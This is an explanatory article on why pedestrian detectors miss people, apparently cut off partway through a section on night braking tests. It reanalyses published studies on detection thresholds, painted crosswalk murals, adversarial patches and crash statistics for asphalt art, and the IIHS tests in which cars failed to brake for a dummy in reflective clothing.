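# How Road Markings, Clothing and Adversarial Patterns Make Pedestrian Detectors Fail

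## How does a camera system find a pedestrian, and what counts as a miss?

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that draws boxes around the people in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use these detectors to warn drivers and trigger the brakes, and cities use them in roadside cameras that watch crossings and junctions. On ordinary street scenes, the better detectors find nearly everyone. But a jacket, a mural on the crosswalk or a printed pattern designed to fool them can make them miss a plainly visible person. Published figures for these failures range from negligible to almost total, partly because research groups count misses differently.

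### From image to boxes

A frame from a camera above a crossing enters the model as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Layers of small filters compute features from this grid. The early layers respond to edges and changes of colour, and the later ones to combinations of edges, such as the line of a shoulder or a pair of legs. The model uses these features to compute candidate boxes, often thousands of them, most of which lie on empty road. Each box has coordinates, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score.

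Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. The best known are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models, which began in 2015 and now have more than a dozen versions.

Next comes the detection threshold. The software discards every box with a lower score; Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, put the usual setting at about 0.5. The survivors still include several boxes per person, since neighbouring positions on the grid respond to the same body. Non-maximum suppression clears these up. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the step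 with the next-highest box left. This has a cost: when one pedestrian walks half hidden behind another, the rule can delete the second person's box as a duplicate. (Detectors of the DETR family, which date from 2020, learn to output one box per object and mostly do without suppression.)

### When a box counts as a find

A predicted box counts as finding a person if it overlaps the person's true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.33.

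Researchers commonly demand 0.5. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, state the full rule. They take the boxes from the highest score down and match each to the person it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A match is a true positive (TP). A box without a match, or a second box on the same person, is a false positive (FP). A person who has no box at the end is a false negative (FN), in other words a miss. The usual ratios follow from these counts:

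- Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector finds, TP / (TP + FN). The miss rate is one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real, TP / (TP + FP).
- The false discovery rate is the share of reported pedestrians that are not real, FP / (TP + FP). At the same threshold it equals one minus precision.
- F1 combines the first two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are.

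In a hypothetical scene with ten pedestrians, the detector outputs twelve boxes before applying a score threshold. Nine are on pedestrians, with scores of 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.28. The other three are on a signpost (0.62), a reflection in a shop window (0.34) and a litter bin (0.15). The tenth pedestrian has no box.

| Threshold | People found | People missed | False boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 | False discovery rate |
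|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.182 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.250 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.25 finds three more people but adds two false alarms. A false alarm can make a car brake hard for a signpost with traffic close behind, so engineers cannot simply set the threshold near zero. Going below 0.25 would find no one else anyway, because no threshold can recover a person for whom the model formed no box.

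Average precision (AP) lets one compare detectors without choosing a score threshold. As *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains, it is computed by ranking the boxes by score, calculating precision and recall at each rank, and averaging precision over all levels of recall. In the example, precision is 1 for the first six people and 0.875, 0.889 and 0.818 for the next three, while the tenth contributes 0, so AP is about 0.86. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. "mAP@0.5" fixes the IoU at 0.5, whereas the main score for COCO, a large public image collection, averages over ten IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. AP is convenient for ranking models, but an installed camera runs at one score threshold, and AP does not measure how many people the camera misses at that threshold.

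The share of pedestrians a detector misses can depend heavily on the threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. ALFNet missed 7.17% of them with no threshold, 34.11% at a threshold of 0.25, 43.94% at 0.5, and 60.62% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1.20% to only 10.80% over the same range.

The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test images or frames in which the person is not detected at a stated threshold and IoU. The rate depends on both settings and needs a control for comparison. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) rendered some figures in clothing with a designed pattern and others in plain white, and ran a YOLO-v2 detector on both. At an IoU of 0.5, the detector missed the figure in 89.71% of cases with the pattern and 16.95% with plain white. At an IoU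 of 0.9, it missed 99.43% and 98.86%. The results at 0.9 are worthless as evidence of an attack, because a box 40 pixels wide fails at that setting if it is three pixels off. The results at 0.5 are informative, but the 89.71% should be compared with the 16.95% missed in plain white rather than with zero.

In video at 25 frames a second, a single missed frame lasts 40 milliseconds, and tracking software, which links boxes from one frame to the next, can often fill the gap. The same success rate may describe scattered misses like this or an unbroken run of misses lasting several seconds, but only the long run prevents the software from tracking the person at all.

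A single row of a results table can mix figures calculated at different thresholds. For one painted crosswalk design, *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art* (Ma, Enan and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 0.983 and a false discovery rate of 0.544. At a single threshold the two would add up to 1, but the precision is calculated at whichever threshold gives the highest F1 on those images, and the false discovery rate at a fixed threshold of 0.3. The fixed threshold is closer to what an operator would experience, because nobody running a real camera can pick the threshold after the fact.

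### What a detector learns besides the human outline

Engineers train a detector on images with hand-drawn boxes around pedestrians, without giving it a description of a person. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its output boxes agree with the drawn ones. The weights can come to encode any regularity in the images that improves this agreement, including the edges of limbs and the grey road beneath them.

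*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what was for some years the standard view, that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. The researchers damaged one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. The widely used network ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away and 83% when they cut each picture into nine tiles and shuffled them. When they shuffled 36 smaller tiles, which breaks up local shape, it kept 28%. In that last test, human volunteers kept 76%, and the same network with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. These networks are classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box around it, so the percentages may not apply to detectors. If detectors also rely on local shape, a busy pattern that cuts across the edges of a body could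 impair detection more than a change of colour would.

Surroundings also affect detection. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects of thirty kinds onto new natural backgrounds without changing the objects themselves. Across five detectors, at a threshold of 0.25, misses rose by 90% to 227% over each detector's own baseline. Most of the added misses seem to have occurred because no candidate box overlapped the object enough, as with the tenth pedestrian in the worked example, and fewer because the unfamiliar scene lowered a box's score below the threshold. On the least likely backgrounds, the share of objects with any sufficiently overlapping candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the candidates that did form fell by only 3.34%. A lower threshold would therefore not have helped much.

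AP barely reflected this. For Faster R-CNN, the detector with the 227% rise, it stayed at 89% of its original level on the summary measure that Zlotnikov and colleagues use. Seams and odd lighting from the pasting are unlikely to be the only cause of the extra misses, because the same tendency appeared in unedited photographs. In those, misses were 29% to 66% more frequent for objects in unlikely scenes than in scenes of middling likelihood.

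*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) shows how narrow the learning can be. A YOLOv7 model trained only on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, reached 11.1% mAP on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam images, 56.2 points below the in-domain result. Starting the models from random weights probably exaggerated the gap, because developers normally start from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied collection.

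Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found more misses among people who stood with their legs together, kept their elbows straight or appeared side-on. A person crossing in front of a car appears side-on to its camera.

### Three places for a camera

A fixed roadside camera covers one scene from above; Huang and colleagues mounted theirs at three and five metres. The camera doesn't control any vehicle's brakes, but if its detector misses someone, a warning to approaching vehicles may not go out. Because the background hardly changes, training on the camera's own footage gives excellent test results. Ma and colleagues' detector found every pedestrian in unaltered test images from the junction where they had collected the training images. But a detector trained this way can fail when the background does change. *Detection and Identification of Penguins Using Appearance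 and Motion Features* (2026) describes a detector for fixed-camera video that often failed when a penguin appeared against a background absent from the training images. Although that study was of penguins, repainting a crossing changes the background in a comparable way.

In a car with driver assistance, detection feeds a forward collision warning and then automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. The driver stays responsible throughout. Some of these cars combine cameras with other sensors, and some rely on cameras alone (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022). Detecting an object does not guarantee a response. Their paper, *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, describes earlier trials in which the test car often labelled a traffic cone correctly but took no action to avoid it.

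An automated vehicle drives without a supervising human and usually carries cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A printed pattern changes colours but not distances, so in principle radar or lidar can register an obstacle that the camera's detector missed. Tracking and planning software also process the detector's output before the car acts, so a detection error may not cause a wrong manoeuvre. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) gives an example from a simulator, involving a false object rather than a hidden person. A pedestrian carried a pattern meant to make a car stop for a stop sign that was not there. The pattern worked on a YOLOv5 detector but never stopped the simulated car.

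### Accident or attack

Incidental degradation is a loss of detection caused by an appearance that nobody chose in order to fool a detector. In an adversarial attack, somebody chose or designed the appearance for that purpose. Ma and colleagues draw much the same line between "benign" and "adversarial" street art. The distinction depends on why the appearance was chosen, which can't be determined from the image alone. If a city commissions a mural that happens to hide people, the loss is incidental, but painting the same mural at another crossing because it hides people is an attack, even though the two cameras may record the same thing. Similarly, wearing a shop-bought jacket that detectors miss is an attack if the wearer chose it for that reason, but not if they just liked the colour.

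How to estimate the risk depends on whether the degradation is incidental or deliberate. For incidental degradation, the useful number is the average miss rate over a fair sample of the murals, clothes and weather that a system will meet. An attacker searches for the worst case and picks the time and place, so a low average miss rate does not limit what an attack can achieve. Likewise, we can infer very little from the success of a carefully optimised pattern about how often an ordinary coat hides its wearer.

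How well an attacker can design a pattern depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully and can compute how each part of the pattern changes the model's scores. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on one model and uses it against another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the pattern to get past it. A pattern can lose much of its effect when transferred to another model, and the loss is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern on YOLO-v2, where it hid the wearer in 89.71% of cases. With the same pattern in view, recall (the share of people detected) was 63.81% for the newer YOLO-v8n and 92.38% for YOLO-v12n, a model from 2025.

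## Do painted crosswalks hide the people walking on them?

Murals and decorative patterns on crosswalks, intersections and other road surfaces are called asphalt art. Cities commission them to brighten streets and to make drivers slow down and notice pedestrians. Only one published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a roadside camera's detector still finds pedestrians on these surfaces. Ma and colleagues, at Clemson University in South Carolina, found that plain coloured backgrounds did not impair detection, but two of nine real murals each hid about three in ten pedestrians from the detector. However, the paint was added digitally, and the detector had been trained on a single unpainted junction.

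### Nine murals, the same pedestrians

The researchers used a fixed camera above a T-junction with three crosswalks on the Clemson campus, part of a testbed for warning vehicles about pedestrians. They recorded four 15-minute sessions, took two frames a second and discarded the frames without people, which left 514. They drew boxes around the pedestrians by hand, then trained a YOLOv7 detector on 360 frames, using 77 for validation and 77 for testing. The layers that compute features started with weights from an existing model, and "person" was the detector's only class.

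The researchers chose nine artworks from the projects of Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation that supports asphalt art, and extracted each pattern from a photograph of the real street. They warped the patterns to fit the perspective of the three crosswalks. In each test frame, they used a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, to cut out the pedestrians and vehicles. They then laid the artwork over the crosswalk and put the people back where they had stood, so every mural had the same pedestrians in the same poses as the plain crosswalk.

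| Surface | Design | Best F1 | Precision | Recall | AP | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain crossing | Ordinary markings | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Color 1 | White stripes on colour | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.009 |
| Color 2 | White stripes on colour | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.009 |
| Pattern 1 | White stripes on a pattern | 0.967 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.028 |
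| Pattern 2 | White stripes on a pattern | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.009 |
| Art 1 | Freeform | 0.804 | 0.927 | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.030 |
| Art 2 | Freeform | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.011 |
| Bees | Animals | 0.878 | 0.938 | 0.826 | 0.870 | 0.013 |
| Birds | Animals | 0.806 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.014 |
| Rabbits | Animals | 0.924 | 0.970 | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.012 |

The murals caused the detector to miss pedestrians, but rarely to report ones who weren't there. Even on Art 1, the false discovery rate was only 3%. Across all nine designs, the detector missed an average of 11% of pedestrians, but nine murals are a small sample and they differ a good deal. If they were a random sample of the world's painted crosswalks, the true average could plausibly lie between 2% and 20%. However, the researchers chose them to cover a range of styles, not at random.

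Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to visual complexity, animal figures and dense textures, but they did not measure complexity, and the absence of white stripes could explain the results equally well. Recall stayed at 0.945 or higher on the four designs with white stripes. It ranged from 0.700 to 0.923 on the five freeform and animal designs, whose descriptions mention no stripes. The detector had trained on people crossing ordinary markings, so the missing stripes may have lowered recall more than the added artwork did. Adding white stripes to Art 1 and Birds would separate the two explanations. Neither explains why recall differed by 21 points between Art 1 and Art 2, which are both freeform designs.

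### How much weight the figures can bear

Ma and colleagues do not give the number of pedestrians in the test frames, but the ratios are consistent with about 110. With 110 pedestrians, the detector would have found 78 on Art 1 (78/110 = 0.709) and 77 on Birds (0.700). On the plain crossing it would have found all 110 and added one false box, which gives the precision of 0.991. Birds and Art 1 would therefore differ by one person, as would Pattern 2 and the plain crossing.

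If the 110 sightings were independent, the standard error of a recall p would be √(p(1 − p)/110). For Art 1, that gives a standard error of 0.043 and a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.79.

The sightings are not independent, because the frames are half a second apart and neighbouring ones show the same person. At that rate, the 514 frames with people in them cover only 4 minutes and 17 seconds. If a typical crossing takes ten seconds, the collection holds a few dozen walks. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sightings per walk and ρ is the correlation between them. If the test set holds three sightings of each walk, with a correlation of 0.5, the 110 sightings count as 55 independent ones, and the interval for Art 1 widens to roughly 0.59 to 0.83. With twenty sightings per walk, they would count as only about ten, and the upper end of the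 interval would be close to 1.

Which of these cases applies depends on how the researchers divided the frames, and they report only the proportions. A random division would have spread each walk over the training and test sets. That would keep m small, but it would also make a perfect score on the plain crossing easy to get, because the detector would have trained on nearly identical frames. Sampling chance still doesn't explain the loss on Art 1 for the people in these frames, because each served as their own control and the detector found every one of them on the plain crossing. It is uncertain how far the result applies to other pedestrians.

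The choice of threshold makes the murals look less harmful than they would be in use. Each recall figure was measured at the threshold that gave the best F1 for that surface, but an installed camera keeps one threshold. For Art 1, recall at a fixed threshold of 0.3 can be estimated from the false discovery rate in the table, which applies to that threshold, assuming the researchers matched boxes to people in the same way for both figures. At the best-F1 threshold, the detector produced 78 correct boxes and about 6 false ones, so 7% were false. At 0.3, only 3% were false, so 0.3 was the stricter threshold and left at most 78 correct boxes. A rate of 0.030 is then possible only with 2 false boxes and 64 or 65 correct ones, or with 1 false box and 32 correct ones.

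At a threshold of 0.3, recall was therefore at most 0.59 on Art 1, between 0.62 and 0.66 on Birds, and at least 0.95 on the plain crossing. An operator who left the threshold at 0.3 would have missed about four in ten people on Art 1, rather than three.

The table doesn't show whether the misses are spread out or consecutive. If one part of a mural causes most of them, the detector may miss a person for as long as they are walking over that part.

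A more serious limit of the study is that all 360 training frames showed one junction with one road surface. The experiment reproduces a realistic case, in which a city paints a crosswalk under a camera whose detector was trained on that camera's own footage. It is much weaker evidence about detectors trained on thousands of different streets. Ma and colleagues did not test such a detector on the murals. Nor did they retrain their own detector with some painted frames, which a city could do after painting; training on varied road surfaces is itself a defence. They also did not compare the murals with any ordinary disturbance. Wet leaves or a dusting of snow might have impaired this detector just as much as the painted birds did.

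Cutting people out and pasting them back can itself confuse a detector, because the outline may keep a rim of the old asphalt or leave out the person's shadow. The proper control would be to paste the pedestrians back onto the plain crosswalk, but Ma and colleagues report no such test. The two coloured designs largely serve the same purpose, because their frames went through the same editing and the detector still found everyone. Pasting alone therefore does not explain the missed detections. It could still contribute on the busier murals, where a rim of grey asphalt around a leg would stand out differently, and only a re-pasted control for each type of surface could rule that out.

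The researchers stress that they tested digital murals, not painted ones. They say their images may not capture lighting, shadows, reflections, occlusion and motion blur, among other things. Real paint also fades and collects tyre marks. A worn mural would probably contrast less with trousers than a clean digital one does, so the experiment may overstate the effect in that respect. Hard shadows or glare on wet paint could instead make the effect stronger than it was in the experiment.

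### Designs made to fool the detector

In the second half of the study, Ma and colleagues acted as a white-box attacker who could change only the crosswalk. They first tried adding optimised noise to an existing mural while keeping its appearance much the same, but this failed. The noise changed nothing on Color 1. On Art 1, recall rose from 0.709 to 0.736, which means about three more people were detected, and AP rose from 0.744 to 0.821. The paper's text mentions a slight drop in false discoveries, but its tables show a small rise, from 0.030 to 0.037.

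The researchers suggest that YOLOv7 resists such noise because its training already includes randomly disturbed images. They may be right, but a failed search is weak evidence of resistance, because a better search, or one allowed to make more visible changes, might have succeeded.

An artwork designed to make the detector fail reduced its performance far more. Recall fell to 0.518, meaning the detector found 57 of 110 people, and average precision (AP) fell to 0.641. The false discovery rate rose to 0.544.

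Precision in the same row is still 0.983 because it was measured at the best-F1 threshold, while the false discovery rate was measured at a threshold of 0.3. At the best-F1 threshold, the detector output 57 correct boxes and one false box (57/58 = 0.983). That threshold must have been well above 0.3, because at 0.3 the false boxes outnumbered the correct ones. Lowering the threshold never removes a correct box, so at least 57 remained at 0.3. A false discovery rate of 0.544 then requires at least 68 false boxes in the 77 frames, or nearly one per frame, which would be expected if the detector repeatedly mistook the same part of the painting for a person. An operator whose camera covers this design could raise the threshold and miss half the pedestrians, or leave it at 0.3 and receive more false reports than true ones.

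By the same reasoning, the deliberate design has a smaller advantage over an innocent one than it seems. At the 0.3 setting, the detector found at least 52% of the people on the purpose-made artwork and at most 59% on Art 1, so the attack may have hidden people no better than a mural that some city had already painted, though it added false pedestrians. The researchers also developed the design by testing candidates and refining them based on the results. If they did this on the 77 test frames, part of its success is luck that new footage would not repeat.

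### How the ground changes a person's score

A detector can miss a person whose own pixels have not changed, partly because the rectangular bounding box around the person also contains road. The road shows between the legs, beside the head and under the arms, and a patterned road puts new edges right next to the edges of the body.

The score also depends on pixels outside the box. A filter three pixels wide computes each output from a 3 × 3 patch of the image. After a second layer of such filters, each value depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and after a third, on 7 × 7. Layers that halve the resolution make this area, called the receptive field, grow much faster. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that in YOLO-type detectors the receptive field of a final score covers the whole image. An older detector, R-CNN,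 processed each candidate region separately and so could not use the surroundings, but it was much slower and less accurate.

Suppose that the pixels of a pedestrian's body add 2.0 to a raw score s and that a familiar crossing around them adds 0.5. The detector converts s to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.92 for s = 2.5. If an unfamiliar surface contributes −3.0 instead, s falls to −1.0 and the confidence to 0.27. A threshold of 0.3 then removes the box, although the body looks the same. Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but training can give them weights like these when people in the training images usually stand on grey asphalt.

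Saha and colleagues showed that a patch can weaken detection of objects it does not overlap. They placed an optimised patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner, and kept only images in which it did not overlap any object of the kind under attack. They also ignored false boxes on the patch itself, so any fall in AP had to come from real objects. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, patches tailored to each image lowered a YOLOv2 detector's mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%, and its AP for people from 75.62% to 59.87%. On KITTI, the German street scenes, a single patch for all images lowered the AP for people from 51.7% to 34.2%.

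The most convincing evidence that context is responsible comes from a detector whose last layers Saha and colleagues rebuilt with filters one pixel wide, which shrank the receptive field. The corner patch then had almost no effect, with mAP at 59.55% without it and 59.57% with it. But the rebuilt detector was 17 points worse than the original on normal images, so a detector gets much of its accuracy from the surroundings. A milder remedy, penalising influence from outside the box during training, lowered mAP by less than one point on normal images and raised it under attack from 56.24% to 64.84%. For people the gain was small, from 65.2% to 67.05%.

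In the same experiments, only the optimised patch impaired detection from a distance. A plain white patch, a patch of random noise and a picture of an unrelated object left mAP within 0.3 points of its normal level, so the results do not mean that any busy object in view will hide a pedestrian. Nobody had optimised the birds or the freeform murals at Clemson, so their effect probably came from paint close to the body, or from a detector trained on one background, rather than from context across the whole scene.

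*Role of Spatial Context* also bears on Ma and colleagues' statement that, as far as they know, nobody had explored interference with pedestrian detectors from the background. The claim is mistaken in that general form, because Lee and Kolter (2019) had already built a patch that suppressed detections elsewhere in the image. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, they suggested that a sign on the sidewalk might make an autonomous car's vision system miss pedestrians.

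Their patch reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 on the COCO collection from 55.4% to 13.8%. At a threshold of 0.5, which is usual for live video, mAP fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. The patch appeared at random positions and must sometimes have covered part of an object, but it never took up more than about 8% of the image, so covering cannot explain most of the loss. The researchers then printed the patch and showed it to a live webcam. It also suppressed detections there, though less well for distant objects, and some confident detections survived. They give no miss rate for this demonstration.

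Other researchers had changed the whole background. A survey of image recognition in aerial and satellite pictures, *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), describes attacks that alter only the target's surroundings. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, did this for many kinds of object and displayed the background on an LED screen in their physical tests. Ma and colleagues can fairly claim two new contributions. They studied paint on a crosswalk and, more importantly, tested murals that nobody had designed to deceive a camera, whereas the earlier researchers had searched for the most damaging patterns they could find.

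### Patterns on the road since then

No one appears to have repeated the Clemson experiment on a real street or published another ground pattern that hides pedestrians. In the nearest later work, *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tried to cause the opposite error, making a detector report a vehicle that was not there. They placed car-sized posters on the road in images from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. They targeted 3D detectors, which use a car's cameras to estimate where objects are in space.

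They tested six versions of three detectors, each with 2,000 poster placements between 7 and 10 metres from the car. A placement counted as a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Posters designed to look like ordinary road surface succeeded in 37% to 63% of placements, and random patterns succeeded in 1.4% to 8.0%. With no poster, detections of real objects nearby counted as successes in 1.2% to 1.5% of cases.

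Another of their controls, a plain photograph of a vehicle, is more relevant to asphalt art. It had not been optimised to fool detectors, but it made them report a vehicle in 6% to 45% of placements. On one detector, its rate was within four percentage points of the optimised poster's. A realistic picture on the ground can evidently be detected as the thing it depicts, even when nobody intends an attack. These rates overstate how often a car would react, because Wang and colleagues counted any object with a confidence above 0.1. They also come from digital images, although the researchers ran physical trials as well. The study did not test whether a painted human figure would make detectors report a nonexistent pedestrian, though the false boxes at Clemson make it plausible.

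Wang and colleagues say that hiding an object usually requires physical access to it, which limits such attacks in practice. A pattern on the ground would remove that limit, since the attacker would not need to approach the pedestrian.

### What the crash record shows

Cities paint crosswalks for human drivers, and most of the case that it works rests on Sam Schwartz's *Asphalt Art Safety Study* (2022). The engineering consultancy prepared it for Bloomberg Philanthropies, which has an interest in the answer. Its engineers looked at 150 locations and kept 17, in five US states, that had known painting dates and at least a year of crash records on either side. On average they had 48 months of records from before the painting and 33 from after it. The rate of crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users fell by 50%. (Ma and colleagues quote this as a fall in crashes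 involving pedestrians, which is slightly too narrow.)

The percentage is based on 13 crashes before the painting and 6 after. Ten of the 17 sites had none in either period. With so few crashes, the result depends on the method of calculation and on a single junction in Brooklyn. That junction had six of the crashes in the 30 months before the painting and one in the 35 months after. The city had also closed one arm of the junction and restricted turns there.

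| Calculation | Before (crashes per site per year) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 17 site rates | 0.26 | 0.13 | −50% |
| All crashes divided by all months | 0.19 | 0.13 | −32% |
| Average of site rates, without Brooklyn | 0.13 | 0.12 | −8% |
| All crashes divided by all months, without Brooklyn | 0.11 | 0.11 | +8% |
| Nine sites with art on the crosswalk only, all crashes divided by all months | 0.18 | 0.19 | +8% |

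The engineers published all the lines except the two without Brooklyn, which are recalculated from the crash counts at each site. They also left out the sites with the most and the fewest crashes of all kinds, Atlanta and New Brunswick, but kept Brooklyn, and the fall grew to 61%. Even with every site included, 13 and 6 crashes are compatible with anything from a fall of about 74% to a rise of about 78%.

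Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because crash counts at any one junction vary by chance. If officials choose a junction for treatment after a few bad years, the next few years will usually look better whatever they do. Comparing the painted sites with similar unpainted ones would correct for this, and Sam Schwartz's engineers themselves call such control groups critical for further work. Other things also changed. Some sites got raised crosswalks or better sidewalks along with the paint, several of the later periods overlapped with the pandemic, and bicycle traffic near the Atlanta site almost tripled.

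The engineers also filmed five intersections before and after painting. The share of crossings that involved a conflict with a driver fell from 4.7% (104 of 2,201) to 3.5% (80 of 2,264). Most conflicts were mild, such as a turning driver braking to let someone cross, and the number of serious ones fell from 19 to 16.

Another headline figure is the share of crossings at which every driver yielded, which rose from 50% to 63% at the three intersections without signals. Most of that rise could reflect a change in how many crossings came from each intersection. One intersection, where drivers had already been yielding 69% of the time, accounted for 36 of the 112 crossings before the painting and 93 of the 161 after it. If drivers at each intersection had behaved as before, this shift alone would have raised the combined share to 61%.

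Asphalt art may well help drivers notice people, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. Even a firm estimate wouldn't show how the art affects cameras, because crash counts reflect what drivers did, mostly without help from a roadside detector. A mural could easily catch a driver's eye and still make a detector miss three pedestrians in ten. Researchers could test this cheaply by running a pedestrian detector on films of the same crossing before and after painting, with real paint and shadows and nothing pasted in.

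### What the rules require

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration sets the standards for road markings in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). There was a long dispute over whether the manual allowed art on crosswalks. In 2022, Sam Schwartz's engineers wrote that official interpretations of the 2009 edition generally treated such art as non-compliant on roads open to traffic, but they argued that the manual did not prohibit it. Some local authorities approved projects anyway, while others refused. The National Association of City Transportation Officials and the professional institute of traffic engineers both asked for the next edition to allow crosswalk art.

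According to the summary by Ma and colleagues, the 11th edition, in force since January 2024, permits decorative treatments under local oversight. The art must not interfere with official traffic control devices, imitate regulatory markings, or reduce the contrast that keeps a crosswalk visible and accessible. The local authority should assess the effects on safety before installation.

These conditions protect people who see the road with their own eyes, and none of those in the summary requires a test with a camera. The contrast rule may still help detectors, because it favours designs that keep the crosswalk markings distinct, and at Clemson the detector missed the fewest people on designs with white stripes. Authorities are already expected to assess safety under the manual, so one with a pedestrian camera at the site could include the detector in that assessment.

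## Why do some cars fail to brake for people in reflective clothing?

The mural experiment measured only a detector's output, but safety organisations have tested how whole cars respond to reflective clothing. They ran the tests at night on closed tracks, with a moving dummy as the pedestrian. Some cars braked for a dummy in dark clothes but hit the same dummy in reflective workwear. This is incidental degradation, since people wear reflective clothing to be noticed.

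Reflective clothing uses retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it. A driver sits not far above the headlamps, so strips of the material look bright to the driver while the rest of the wearer's body stays dark. A camera behind the windscreen receives much the same light.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians was already weak at night. Earlier research summarised in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but the benefit disappears at night on unlit roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

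### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult dummy that entered a crosswalk from the near side of the road in some runs and the far side in others. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, or black clothing with either a retroreflective running jacket or reflective strips three centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Strips in those places help human drivers quickly recognise the movement of a walking person. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends.

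The researchers tested each combination of outfit, lighting and side up to three times, stopping after two runs if the car braked almost fully in both or hardly at all in both. Their averages combine the two sides, so each comes from at most six runs and typically about four. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

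| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
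| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all four outfits, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of its 59. Press reports often present these figures as results for reflective clothing, but both cars also hit the dummy many times when it wore plain black. One can see the effect of the reflectors only by comparing outfits under the same lighting.

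The Mazda slowed by 30% to 84% for black clothing, but did not slow at all when the same clothing had reflective strips. The Honda's results are less clear. On an unlit road with low beams, it did not slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether reflectors made its response worse. At 20 lux, it slowed by 39% for black clothing and 62% for white, but did not slow for the jacket or the strips.

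More light helped both cars when the dummy wore black but made no difference with the reflective strips. High beams also helped with black clothing on an unlit road, the only condition in which Kidd and Spivey tried them (40% for the Honda, 68% for the Mazda). With white clothing, the Honda's average fell from 95% to 62% as the lighting doubled, and the Mazda's fell from 38% to 32%. Kidd and Spivey write that they saw no evidence of lighting making the braking worse. That seems to conflict with the Honda's drop, although two runs without braking out of five would be enough to produce an average near 60%.

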